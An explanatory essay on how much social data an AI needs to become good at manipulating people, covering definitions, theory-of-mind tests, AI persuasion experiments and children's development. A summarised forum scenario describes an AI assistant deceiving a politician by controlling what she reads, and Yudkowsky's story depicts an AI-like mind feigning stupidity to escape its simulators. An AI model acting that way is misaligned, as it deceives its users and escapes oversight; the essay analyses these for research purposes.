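# How much social data an AI needs to become good at manipulating people

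## What counts as social data and as skill at manipulation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from written text. People now talk with them about politics, money and health, and researchers, companies and regulators want to know how good these models could become at manipulating their users. That depends partly on how much a learner has to read, watch or try out before it can reliably change what somebody believes or does.

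A five-year-old who wants to keep the chocolate can send a younger brother to the wrong cupboard, after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words. The openly released models used as persuaders in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) were trained on between 2.4 and 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). That is tens or hundreds of thousands of times as much language. The child has also practised on a brother, whereas training on this text involved no interaction with anyone. Either children learn far more from each word, or they start with part of the skill built in, or word count is the wrong measure of social data.

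Social data here means any record or experience from which a learner can find out how people think, feel, decide and respond to one another. Examples include novels and playground quarrels, but not tables of boiling points.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, often covertly. Deception is causing someone to believe something false in order to achieve a goal.

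Suppose nine-year-old Mira and her brother Tom both want the last chocolate. She can point out that he has had two and she has had none. She can sulk and tell him she won't play with him all weekend if he takes it. She can falsely tell him that their mother has counted the chocolates. Or she can truthfully say that she saw their mother put the box in the top cupboard, but leave out that the box is no longer there.

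All of these are persuasion if they work. Only the appeal to fairness gives Tom a real reason and leaves him to weigh it. The sulking is manipulation without deception, since Tom knows exactly what Mira wants and what will happen if he crosses her. The story about the counted chocolates is a lie. The remark about the top cupboard is true but deceives him just as well, which philosophers call a palter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that deceiving someone doesn't require a statement. For example, a householder who wants to catch a thief can deceive him by packing a bag as if for a holiday.

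Most AI researchers treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, and deception as a kind of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way, defining manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, relates the terms in the same way but warns that some researchers use "persuasion" only for the fair kind, so the word's meaning can differ between papers.

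The boundary of manipulation is less clear than the nesting suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups philosophical accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds clear cases that each one misses. The definition says "often covertly" because nagging and guilt trips wouldn't count if manipulation had to be hidden. 'Any non-rational influence' would be too broad a definition, since it would include dressing up for a job interview.

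The traditional definition of deception is hard to apply to machines. It requires a deceiver to intentionally cause a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false, and people dispute whether a language model intends or thinks anything. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI persuasion, drops the requirement of intent for persuasion. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him. Dropping purpose entirely would go too far for deception, because the term would then cover a chatbot that gets a date wrong through a gap in its training, which misleads the user but gains nothing. Requiring that the false belief be caused "to gain an end" is a usable middle course. The end can be a score in a game or a task set by a user, so calling the result deception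 doesn't require a view about the machine's inner life.

### Knowing what someone else believes

Each of Mira's tactics depends on a fact about Tom. The appeal to fairness works only if he cares about fairness, and the palter works only if he did not see her carry the box upstairs. Psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind, which means working out what others believe, want and know, and using that to predict their behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the everyday example of seeing a woman search through her purse and supposing that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there.

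The standard test is the false belief task, which measures whether the test-taker expects someone to act on a belief that the test-taker knows is false. In the version that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a second cupboard. The experimenter asks the child taking the test where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The correct answer is the first cupboard, because Maxi didn't see the move. A child who points to the second cupboard has not set aside their own knowledge of where the chocolate is.

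A child could also answer wrongly because they lost track of the story. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version in which a doll called Anne moves a marble belonging to a doll called Sally. To check that children had followed the story, it added two control questions, about where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning. A child's answer about Sally is evidence of how they understand beliefs only if they get both of these right.

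The story has a sequel that involves something close to manipulation. In the version that *Theory of Mind in Pre-school Aged Children* describes, Maxi's brother asks where the chocolate is, and Maxi, who wants to keep it, names the cupboard he thinks is empty. The child has to say which cupboard he names. This is harder than it sounds because Maxi is wrong about where the chocolate is. There are only two cupboards, so the one he names to mislead his brother is the one that holds the chocolate.

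Even so, the child is only watching Maxi. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that tests of this kind are "spectatorial", and that a test-taker could pass the basic one with a rule of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing beliefs to anyone. A persuader needs planning theory of mind, which means using a model of someone's mind to choose actions that will change what they believe or do, including finding out what they think first. For example, someone who wants to turn a friend vegan can pick a better argument after learning whether the friend worries about animals or the climate, or just likes to cook. Likewise, it would help Mira to ask Tom where he has been for the past ten minutes.

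What it means to "have" theory of mind is also ambiguous. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) separates the claim that a model gives the same answers as people from the claim that it reaches them by the same computation. The paper compares this to the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. How a model reaches its answers hardly matters to a person it has fooled. But it matters a good deal for prediction, because a rule like the robot's tends to fail when the situation changes, while a working model of the other person may not.

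### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that might come next.

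Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the computer compares the prediction with the token the writer used, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. Nobody labels the text.

Next-word prediction rewards a model for learning about people, because people wrote the text, very often about other people, and anything that helps anticipate them also helps anticipate the next word. If the Maxi story breaks off after "Maxi walked over to the", a model that has learned only which words tend to appear near "chocolate" will divide its probability between the two cupboards. A model that somehow keeps track of what Maxi saw will predict better. How far models actually learn to do this is an empirical question.

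Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers first train it on examples of instructions and good responses. They then adjust it to produce more of the outputs that human raters prefer, or reward it for solving problems correctly. Without post-training, a model will continue a text but won't reliably answer a question.

Observational social data comes from watching people or reading about them. Pretraining data is of this kind because the model's predictions don't affect what happens in the text. The characters in a novel do the same things whatever the model predicts. Interactive data comes from acting on a person and seeing how that person responds. Some post-training data is interactive, but it is limited because a rater's verdict shows which answer the rater liked and seldom whether it changed the rater's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues used richer interactive data, 56,283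 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade real people, to train a second model that predicts, turn by turn, how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion. Ordinary chatbot use does not automatically count, however many people take part, because a model's parameters stay fixed while it talks and it learns from those conversations only if the developer later trains on them.

### Words, episodes and attempts

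"How much social data" can refer to at least three quantities: the number of words the learner has heard or read, the number of episodes it has watched, or the number of times it has tried to manipulate someone and seen the result. An episode is an occasion on which someone acts on a desire or belief and the action has some result.

Word count is a poor measure of how many episodes a model or a child has taken in. The Maxi story is a complete episode in about fifty words, while a software manual may run to a hundred thousand words and contain none. A model's trillions of tokens include a great deal of text like the manual, so the total overstates its social data. Word count understates a child's social data, because a child at the kitchen table takes in episodes that involve hardly any words, along with the faces and tone of voice that a transcript leaves out.

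Attempts differ more fundamentally from the other two because watching can mislead about causes. For example, a shop might have 100 customers, 50 of them keen and 50 doubtful. Keen customers buy 80% of the time and doubtful ones 20%. Flattery makes no difference to either group. The sales staff can tell who is keen, and they flatter 40 of the keen customers and 10 of the doubtful ones. On average, 34 of the 50 flattered customers will buy (32 keen and 2 doubtful), compared with 16 of the 50 others. An onlooker who records only flattery and sales sees purchase rates of 68% and 32% and concludes that flattery greatly increases sales. A novice who flatters customers at random soon learns that it has no effect.

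Observing more customers doesn't fix this, because even a million would produce the same false gap. The learner needs either a record of how keen each customer was or practice of its own. So a learner with a vast amount of observational data could still be wrong about what its own words will do, while another with a few hundred attempts gets it right.

A system that learns from text has somewhat more to go on than an onlooker, because text includes reports of experiments, sales manuals, and the confessions of swindlers who explain what they tried and why it worked. The system gets the results of these attempts second-hand, and much of the disagreement is about whether that can substitute for practice.

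### How experiments score persuasion

Almost all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one type of experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

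The control group is needed because people's ratings change even without persuasion. People second-guess their first answer, or give a different number the second time for no reason. Suppose both groups start at an average of 49, and afterwards the persuaded group averages 58 and the control group 50. The persuaded group moved by 9 points, but the effect is 8 percentage points, the gap between the groups at the end. This doesn't mean that 8% of people changed their minds, because the effect would be the same if everyone shifted by 8 points or if one person in ten shifted by 80.

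Scores from different studies are hard to compare unless the control groups match. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read cards that favoured one side, so their results measure what talking to the AI adds beyond one-sided reading. They also report odds ratios instead of percentage points. If 30% of people switch sides after a chat and 20% after reading the cards, the odds are 30 to 70 for the chat and 20 to 80 for the cards, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. Because moving a slider takes little commitment, they also asked participants to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment.

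None of these scores shows whether the AI used fair or unfair means. To identify the means, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model mark eight manipulative cues in the AI's replies in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. They measure how often a model uses such cues (its propensity) separately from how much it influences people (its efficacy). Checking the AI's factual claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments, also catches falsehoods, but it would miss manipulation that uses true statements, such as Mira's remark about the top cupboard.

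## Three views of how much social data manipulation requires

People who worry about AI persuasion disagree about how much social data a language model needs to become good at manipulation. One camp thinks manipulation takes practice on real people, which models hardly get. Someone who only observes can study a million sales and still be wrong about whether flattery works, whereas a novice who flatters customers at random soon finds out. Another camp thinks reading is enough, because people have written down so much of what they have tried on one another. An older idea is that a good enough reasoner can work people out from very little data of any kind. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, but the views lead to quite different expectations about which AI systems will be good at manipulation.

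### Learning by practice

The case for practice begins with the fact that neither pretraining nor post-training usually involves trying to change a particular person's mind and finding out whether the attempt worked. Even the ratings used in post-training often come from a second model trained to imitate human raters. This training may teach a model what people believe, what they want and what they are likely to do next, but persuading someone also requires predicting how their actions would depend on what they are told.

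Developers could hire thousands of people for a model to practise on, but good data from such practice seems expensive. They could let the model practise on other AI systems instead, but it may learn tricks that work only on AI systems. Mathematics and programming don't have this problem, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program as often as the developer likes. If practice with people is as expensive as it seems, and practice with AI systems is as poor a substitute, AI systems could become better at mathematics than any mathematician while remaining socially clumsy.

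Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), holds a more general version of this view. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argued that a model has no real expectation about how someone will reply to it, because an unexpected reply doesn't change the model. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to answer. Sutton accepted that the model would respond, but he didn't count the response as a prediction, for the same reason.

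The two also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton pointed to infants who wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed about the seals but thought imitation was a small addition to trial and error.

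Sutton's objection is stronger against a finished model than against pretraining. A written conversation contains both sides, so a model trained to predict all of it must predict the listener's replies as well as the persuader's lines, and training corrects its mistakes. But in pretraining the model never sees a reply to something it has said itself, which can matter a great deal.

### Predicting people and changing them

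In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why with a toy problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It learns that whoever opens a box gets the prize, which is always true of the expert. When the model chooses a box itself, it still predicts the prize every time but finds the frog half the time.

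The same thing can happen with people. Suppose Dana tries to sell solar panels to 100 households. Half of them care about the climate and half about their bills, and a neighbour has told her which are which. The argument that matches a household's concern persuades 90% of households, and the other argument persuades 10%. Dana always uses the matching argument, so she sells to 90 households. Her transcripts include the argument and the household's answer, but not the neighbour's tip.

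A model trained on these transcripts will learn that 90% of households that hear the climate argument buy, and it will learn the same about the argument from bills. Both figures are correct. Now the model takes over Dana's job without the neighbour. Whichever argument it picks will suit only half the households:

P(sale | climate argument) = 0.9

P(sale | do(climate argument)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

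The first line describes what happens when someone sees Dana use the climate argument. The "do" in the second line marks an intervention, which here means that the model chooses the argument without any information about the household. Dana's choice was evidence of what the household cared about, and a model that simply continues the pattern in the transcripts will wrongly treat its own choice as the same kind of evidence.

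A refusal should correct this but may not, because Dana never used the climate argument on a household that cared about bills. If the model uses it and the household says no, the transcripts suggest that this is one of the rare climate-minded households that refuse, and that the climate argument is still the right one. A model that didn't treat its own choice of argument as evidence about the household would conclude from the same refusal that there is a 90% chance the household cares about bills, and would switch arguments.

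More of Dana's transcripts wouldn't help. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem disappears when the model can observe the hidden fact or infer it from what it does observe. A model that asked each household why it was interested in solar panels could reach Dana's 90%. Asking that question is planning theory of mind in its simplest form. But Dana's transcripts wouldn't teach the model to ask, because she already knew the answer and never had to.

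Models do make errors of this kind about people. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, play a shopper deciding whether to buy 40 grocery products at prices from zero to double the usual price. About 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions bought less as the price rose. The simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, even excluding the offers at a price of zero.

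To find out why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details missing from the question. The higher the price in the question, the higher the price the model gave for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, as if the whole shop were more expensive. These prices do rise together in ordinary sales records, but they shouldn't in an experiment that changes one price at random.

Describing the shoppers' age, income and so on improved the results but didn't fix them. Explaining the design of the experiment helped in every model that Gui and Toubia tested. This matters for the argument about practice, because it is hard to see why the explanation would help if reading had taught the models only which things go together. The results were wrong partly because the question left the model to guess why the price was high.

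Gui and Toubia also cite a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, although it consistently overestimated their size. Someone choosing between two messages mostly needs to know which will work better, so overestimating both may do little harm. But these were average effects on large groups, which are easier to predict than one person's reaction to one remark.

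### How reading can teach experimenting

Models may do this well partly because text also records what happened when people intervened, such as in field experiments on voters or letters from parents who have tried many ways to get a child to eat. In the same way, a medical student can learn what a drug did from a trial she didn't run.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how much a learner can get from records like these. They trained an AI agent only to copy an expert. Each round had five variables, connected by a new set of hidden causal links. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what else moved, then used what it had found to push one of the variables as high as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training rounds, but it strongly affected E in the test rounds, where the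 agent could act for itself. The agent discovered the link through its own experiments and scored close to the maximum.

The researchers then gave a similar puzzle in words to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the three possibilities. Chinchilla could solve puzzles about the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. This gives some support to the view that models can learn well from text, since people who write about influence often explain why they think something worked.

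So Dana's transcripts are close to a worst case. A model that has also read about doctors, detectives and good salespeople may have picked up the habit of asking first. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. The agent still had to experiment during the test, the causal systems were small and tidy, and the researchers expect models that also learn actively to do better. People are also harder to experiment on. The agent could change five variables one after another without losing anything, but a householder will probably have shut the door by a salesman's fourth argument.

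### What practice would cost

Practice doesn't look too expensive for a large AI company or a government. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay based heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 5 million hours at $20 an hour, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. That is more than 500 times the number that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their model of how listeners react. By Barnes's figures, advertisers spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, so $100 million is about 0.025% of that year's spending.

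Data quality is more of a problem. Barnes notes that asking people for their opinion straight after a conversation measures what they say, which may not be what they believe, and is little guide to what they will think or do next month. Follow-up surveys are possible, but they make each example slower and more expensive to collect, whereas a correct mathematical proof needs no follow-up because it stays correct.

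*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* mentions cheaper sources of data, such as clicks, users' tone and signs of agreement in conversation, which companies could collect in huge numbers. Some users announce that they are open to changing their minds and later write that the chatbot has convinced them. The review also cites evidence that language models' ratings of how persuasive an argument is agree fairly well with people's ratings, so practice on other AI systems may not be such a poor substitute for practice on people. With any of these sources, a model will learn whatever produces the response it is trained to get, such as a click or a high rating, and that may not be what changes people's minds.

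People who think an AI needs practice to become good at manipulation generally allow for two exceptions. General intelligence might bring social skill with it, or a system might persuade people without much social skill because it has some other advantage, such as knowing more than they do. The second possibility has some support. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders beat champion debaters but lost their advantage when they had to write as slowly and briefly as people do.

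These exceptions make the view more plausible but also much harder to test, because a model's success can be put down to knowledge if it persuades people with many facts, or perhaps to cleverness if it persuades them with tact. The natural prediction to test is that, if practice is necessary, training on real listeners' reactions should improve a model far more than extra text or extra reasoning ability does, especially when success depends on adapting to one individual. It would be strong evidence against the view if a model with no training in persuasion matched experienced human persuaders in a task where facts were of little use and the listener's private beliefs decided the outcome.

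### Learning by reading

A child who gets caught lying learns that a particular lie failed on a particular parent, but doesn't get a detailed account of what both of them were thinking. A reader can learn from thousands of other people's lies, and often gets such an account. A novel, for example, may follow a fraud from the first idea to the trial and describe what the swindler noticed, what the victim wanted to believe, and which small remark nearly exposed the fraud.

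The first reason *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* gives for why language models might be persuasive is that pretraining text contains a great deal of writing meant to convince people. A model that learns to predict this writing could pick up its arguments, rhetoric and emotional language. The second reason is the models' knowledge. Few people can explain how the greenhouse effect works, for example, and a model that can explain it may change someone's attitude to climate change just by clearing up a misunderstanding. Models can also describe obscure versions of conspiracy theories and give the replies to them, which a believer's friends usually can't.

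Barnes also guesses that most persuasion consists of standard tactics: rhetorical flourish, apparent sympathy, and signs of belonging to the listener's group. Language models are good at imitating style, and they have plenty of examples from skilled human persuaders. If she is right, persuasion is easier for a model than work that requires a long, consistent chain of argument.

Reading could also make a system persuasive in a way that requires little insight into people. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) imagines a politician whose AI assistant wants her to distrust a loyal adviser. The assistant has long given her good advice, and when she once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When it raises doubts about the adviser, she finds support everywhere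 she looks, including in a think tank's report and emails from voters, but much of this also comes from AI. She asks for the case in the adviser's favour, and the assistant gives her the weakest arguments available. She never thinks to check whether the assistant is lying, because it is so often right.

The manipulation in this scenario depends on the assistant's record of being useful and its control over what she reads. An assistant could have both without being able to tell from her replies that she was annoyed. The post makes no claim about how much social data this would take, and it assumes a very capable AI and no precautions. Its scenario better supports the idea that systems can do without social skill than the idea that they can learn it from books.

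Besides reading, easily obtained feedback is an important part of Barnes's argument, and the review lists reinforcement learning as a further source of persuasive power. The review compares this to Go, where training by reward produced systems that play better than the people who built them. Both therefore hold that reading can bring a model somewhere near the level of skilled people, and that feedback might take it further.

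The obvious weakness is that the written record of persuasion is lopsided. Archives are full of speeches and advertisements, but few include any record of whose minds they changed. The most successful lies are also missing, or at least not labelled as lies, because the victims never found out. And people who write about their own success are often wrong about what caused it, as the sales staff in the flattery example would have been in crediting their compliments.

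There may also be less to learn about persuasion than people fear. The review points out that advertisers, campaigners and governments have long refined it, so AI might add little to the best human messages, and rival campaigns that use AI might cancel each other out.

If training on human writing is enough, models should persuade about as well as skilled people right after ordinary training, and they should improve with the amount and variety of that writing. Feedback from listeners should help only somewhat. Removing text about people from pretraining should make models much less persuasive, which is why some researchers have proposed it as a safety measure. It would be evidence against this view if training on more text stopped making models more persuasive, or if a small model with good feedback easily beat a much larger one trained only on text.

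### Learning by reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known statement of the idea that a reasoner might need very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second. The pattern turns out to be a message of about four million bits, roughly the size of one photograph. Another arrives ten years later, and then another. Human scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from these pictures.

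They also work out that the senders are slow, not very bright aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Human psychologists reconstruct how such creatures might have evolved, guess how they think, and plan how to persuade them to let humanity out. Once the aliens explain how to reply, people pretend to be stupid and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. From first contact to the end, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us.

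Yudkowsky argues that people badly underestimate how much a small amount of data can reveal. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. Each bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but even within that limit, thirty bits are enough in principle to pick out one possibility from a billion.

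Applied to persuasion, this means that a few good questions could reveal a lot about a person. Suppose one of eight worries might be stopping a man from getting vaccinated. Three yes-or-no questions can identify it, because each answer halves the list. But people forget, lie, and say what sounds respectable. If each answer is right only three-quarters of the time, it carries about 0.19 bits instead of one, and the persuader needs at least 16 questions. If the answers are unrelated to the real worry, no number of questions will identify it, as Yudkowsky accepts.

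Noise increases the number of questions needed to understand someone, but sixteen is still not many. The bigger assumption in the example is the list of eight worries, because someone had to know that these worries stop people from getting vaccinated. A model trained on a wide range of text can produce such a list for nearly any topic, while one trained on no text about people would have to invent it.

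A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued against the apple example in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples attract each other, but a light breeze pushes them with a force billions of times greater. A video of them falling shows two objects moving down side by side, not towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory to someone who has never heard of the Earth. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. More video could not replace such an experiment, because the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing to the ones before it.

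According to titotal, deduction depends on having the right observations, usually from experiments that isolate one factor at a time. Understanding people requires this more than understanding apples does. Whether a man agrees to a vaccination may depend on an argument with his sister that he never mentions. Unlike an apple, he may also work out what the persuader is doing and resist. Barnes suspects that evolution has made people even harder to manipulate, since our ancestors benefited from not being fooled, and so we shouldn't expect many easy ways to do it.

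Still, titotal is arguing against a mind that has seen two or three pictures, and admits that a real AI would have far more to work with. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story can't persuade the aliens by pure thought and have to talk to them first. The more believable version of the view is that a model that has already read a great deal can replace most of the practice with reasoning. It might need only a handful of exchanges with a new person where a less capable model would need thousands.

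On this view, models should become more persuasive as their general reasoning improves and when they are given more time to think. A strong reasoner that had seen little social text should catch up quickly once it began talking to people. If it stayed naive, or if longer thinking did not make models more persuasive, the view would be much less plausible.

### Where the views part

Children's development can help test all three views, but most children are hard to learn from because they hear language, practise on people and get better at reasoning all at the same time. Children who have some of these advantages without the others are more useful. A child with plenty of company but little access to language has many chances to influence people but few to hear about their thoughts. If practice matters most, that child should learn to understand and deceive others at about the usual age. A long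 delay would suggest that much of the learning comes through language. If the skills come from general reasoning, they should appear as reasoning matures, and differences in social experience should matter little.

Everybody agrees that language models learn facts about people from text. The dispute is about whether they also learn to track what a particular person believes, well enough to handle a story unlike any they have read, and how many words this takes. A model that can handle only familiar stories would be poorly equipped to deal with a stranger.

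A persuader may not need this ability. A chatbot that gives everyone the same twenty facts might do very well without considering who is listening. Its success would then be weak evidence that it could handle someone whose trust it had to win, and the practice view could still be right despite many impressive results. If models instead persuade by working out what each listener thinks, the same results would be much stronger evidence that they have learned social skill from reading.

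Feedback is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can train a copy of a model on people's reactions and compare it with the original. The 19 models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 included some trained specifically for persuasion. A large improvement from such training would favour the practice view, but a small one would be harder to interpret. The model could have already learned what it needed from text, or it could be that nobody, however well practised, can change a stranger's mind much in a short conversation.

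## How much social experience children have before they understand minds

The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or 6 million to 60 million by the age of five. The lower figure describes children in homes with little talk, and the higher one is a rough ceiling. The lower figure is more useful here, because a child who has heard that little can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so learning of that kind doesn't depend on the other 54 million words.

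Day-long recordings give a figure between the two. From 2006 to 2009, children in 329 families in the Denver area wore recorders, and software estimated the number of adult words within earshot. The estimate was about 12,300 words in a 12-hour day and barely changed with age after the first few months. Children whose mothers had a college degree heard about 14,800 words a day and the others about 12,000, a difference of some four million words over four years.

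These totals include adults talking to each other. Bergelson (2019) found that the share of speech addressed to the child rises with age because adults talk less to each other. The distinction may matter because, among 29 toddlers in low-income Spanish-speaking families, those who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies, but those who overheard more did not.

The Denver recorders also counted exchanges, in which the child made a speech-like sound and an adult answered within five seconds, or the other way round. Two-year-olds had more than 500 a day. The monthly averages add up to roughly 640,000 exchanges by the fourth birthday. All of these are interactive data, though many are babble and few are attempts to change anyone's mind.

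### When most children pass

The best-known estimate of when children pass the false belief task comes from *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001), in which Wellman, Cross and Watson pooled 178 studies. At 30 months, more than 80% of children answer wrongly. Until about 41 months they do worse than if they guessed, because they name the place where the chocolate really is. Half answer correctly at 44 months, and from about 48 months children do clearly better than chance. The odds of a correct answer nearly triple with each year of age, so just under 60% pass at 48 months and about 75% at 56 months. The fourth birthday is therefore a reasonable estimate of when most children pass.

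The age at which children pass the test varies considerably. Wellman and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were 2.27 times as high in Australia as in the United States, and 1.48 times as high in the United States as in Japan. At the pooled rate of improvement, Australian children are about nine months ahead of American children, who are about four months ahead of Japanese children. Children also did better if someone had moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, or if the chocolate was gone by the time they heard the question.

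These changes helped older children about as much as younger ones. This is some evidence against the idea that three-year-olds already understand false beliefs but fail because the test confuses them, since a less confusing test should then help them most.

### How many of the words are about minds

At the 12,300 words a day measured in the recordings, a child has heard roughly 18 million words by their fourth birthday. Frank's monthly rates give totals of 4.8 million and 48 million.

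For the share of talk that mentions mental states, Sehlstedt, Hansson and Hjelmquist (2024), in *The longitudinal relations between mental state talk and theory of mind*, recorded 80 Swedish parents talking through a set of ten pictures with their children. When the children were two, 1.9% of the parents' words were about thinking or knowing, 0.7% were about emotions and 0.6% were about desires. A year later the figures were 2.9%, 0.9% and 0.5%. If the first set of rates holds from birth to the third birthday, and the second set for the year after that, the estimate is:

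Birth to age three: 13.5 million words × 3.2% ≈ 430,000

Age three to four: 4.5 million words × 4.3% ≈ 190,000

So by the age at which most children pass the test, a child has heard about 620,000 mental-state words, including about 390,000 about thinking and knowing. The total would be about 170,000 using the lower of Frank's rates, or 1.7 million using the higher.

The estimate is probably too high. The pictures showed scenes such as a child making an angry face at another child, which prompt more talk about feelings than everyday life at home does. The calculation also assumes that people talk about minds as often around a baby as they do to a two-year-old looking at pictures.

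Many of these words also give the child no information about anyone's mind. In *I think that's enough*, de Marneffe and Elsner (2015) examined 1,281 remarks to young children that contained verbs such as "think", "know" and "remember". In 41% of them, the verb only softened a claim, as in "I think it's a truck". Only 38% reported what somebody believed or knew. At that rate, about 150,000 of the 390,000 words above would be such reports.

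Even fewer of the remarks concern mistakes like Maxi's. About 5.5% of them reported a belief and also contained a statement that was probably or certainly false. That would be about 21,000 remarks over four years, or 15 a day. This count is too high, because it includes remarks like "I don't think it's in the box", where nobody is mistaken. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it suggests that children come to understand false beliefs after hearing thousands or tens of thousands of remarks about them, rather than millions.

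None of this includes wordless episodes, such as a toddler watching her father search his coat for the keys she has just put in the bin.

### Company without conversation

Deaf children of hearing parents have families to play with, annoy and get things from, but many of them miss most of the conversation around them. Deaf children of deaf, signing parents get language from birth. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of being around people from the effect of learning what people say about one another.

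Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported in 1995 that about two thirds of a group of 26 deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13 failed a simple false belief task. In *Language and Theory of Mind* (2007), Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age, but those with hearing parents were well behind, even on tasks that required little language. This was true whether they used sign language or speech. So neither deafness itself nor a lack of company causes the delay.

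Early access to sound helps deaf children understand minds but doesn't remove their delay. In *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs*, Pluta, Krysztofiak and colleagues (2023) studied 39 deaf Polish children who had received cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve, between 5 and 20 months of age. None of the families used sign language. According to a parent questionnaire, the children had weaker theory of mind than 52 hearing children who were on average ten months younger. In an earlier study by the same team, most children with implants passed the false belief task by age six, about a year and a half late.

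When reading a storybook aloud, the parents of the children with implants mentioned thoughts and emotions about as often as the other parents did. So a shortage of such talk at the time of the study can't explain the gap. The children with implants may have missed too much in their first year, or may still have been catching less of what people said. Pluta and colleagues did find that children with implants had better theory of mind when their parents talked more about emotions, but they found no such link among the hearing children.

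Deaf people in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s. The first pupils created one, and younger pupils learned it from them and developed it further. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the two generations using a false belief task told mostly in pictures. Adults from the first generation used few signs for mental states and did worse on the task than the younger signers, who were in their teens or just past them. Over the next two years, some of the older signers' language developed, and their understanding of false beliefs improved with it.

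The groups were small and not randomly assigned. But the older signers had spent more than twenty years among other people, and must have tried thousands of times to get somebody to do something and seen what happened. That experience didn't give them an ability that most hearing children have at four. This makes it hard to believe that practice on people alone is enough, at least for this part of theory of mind.

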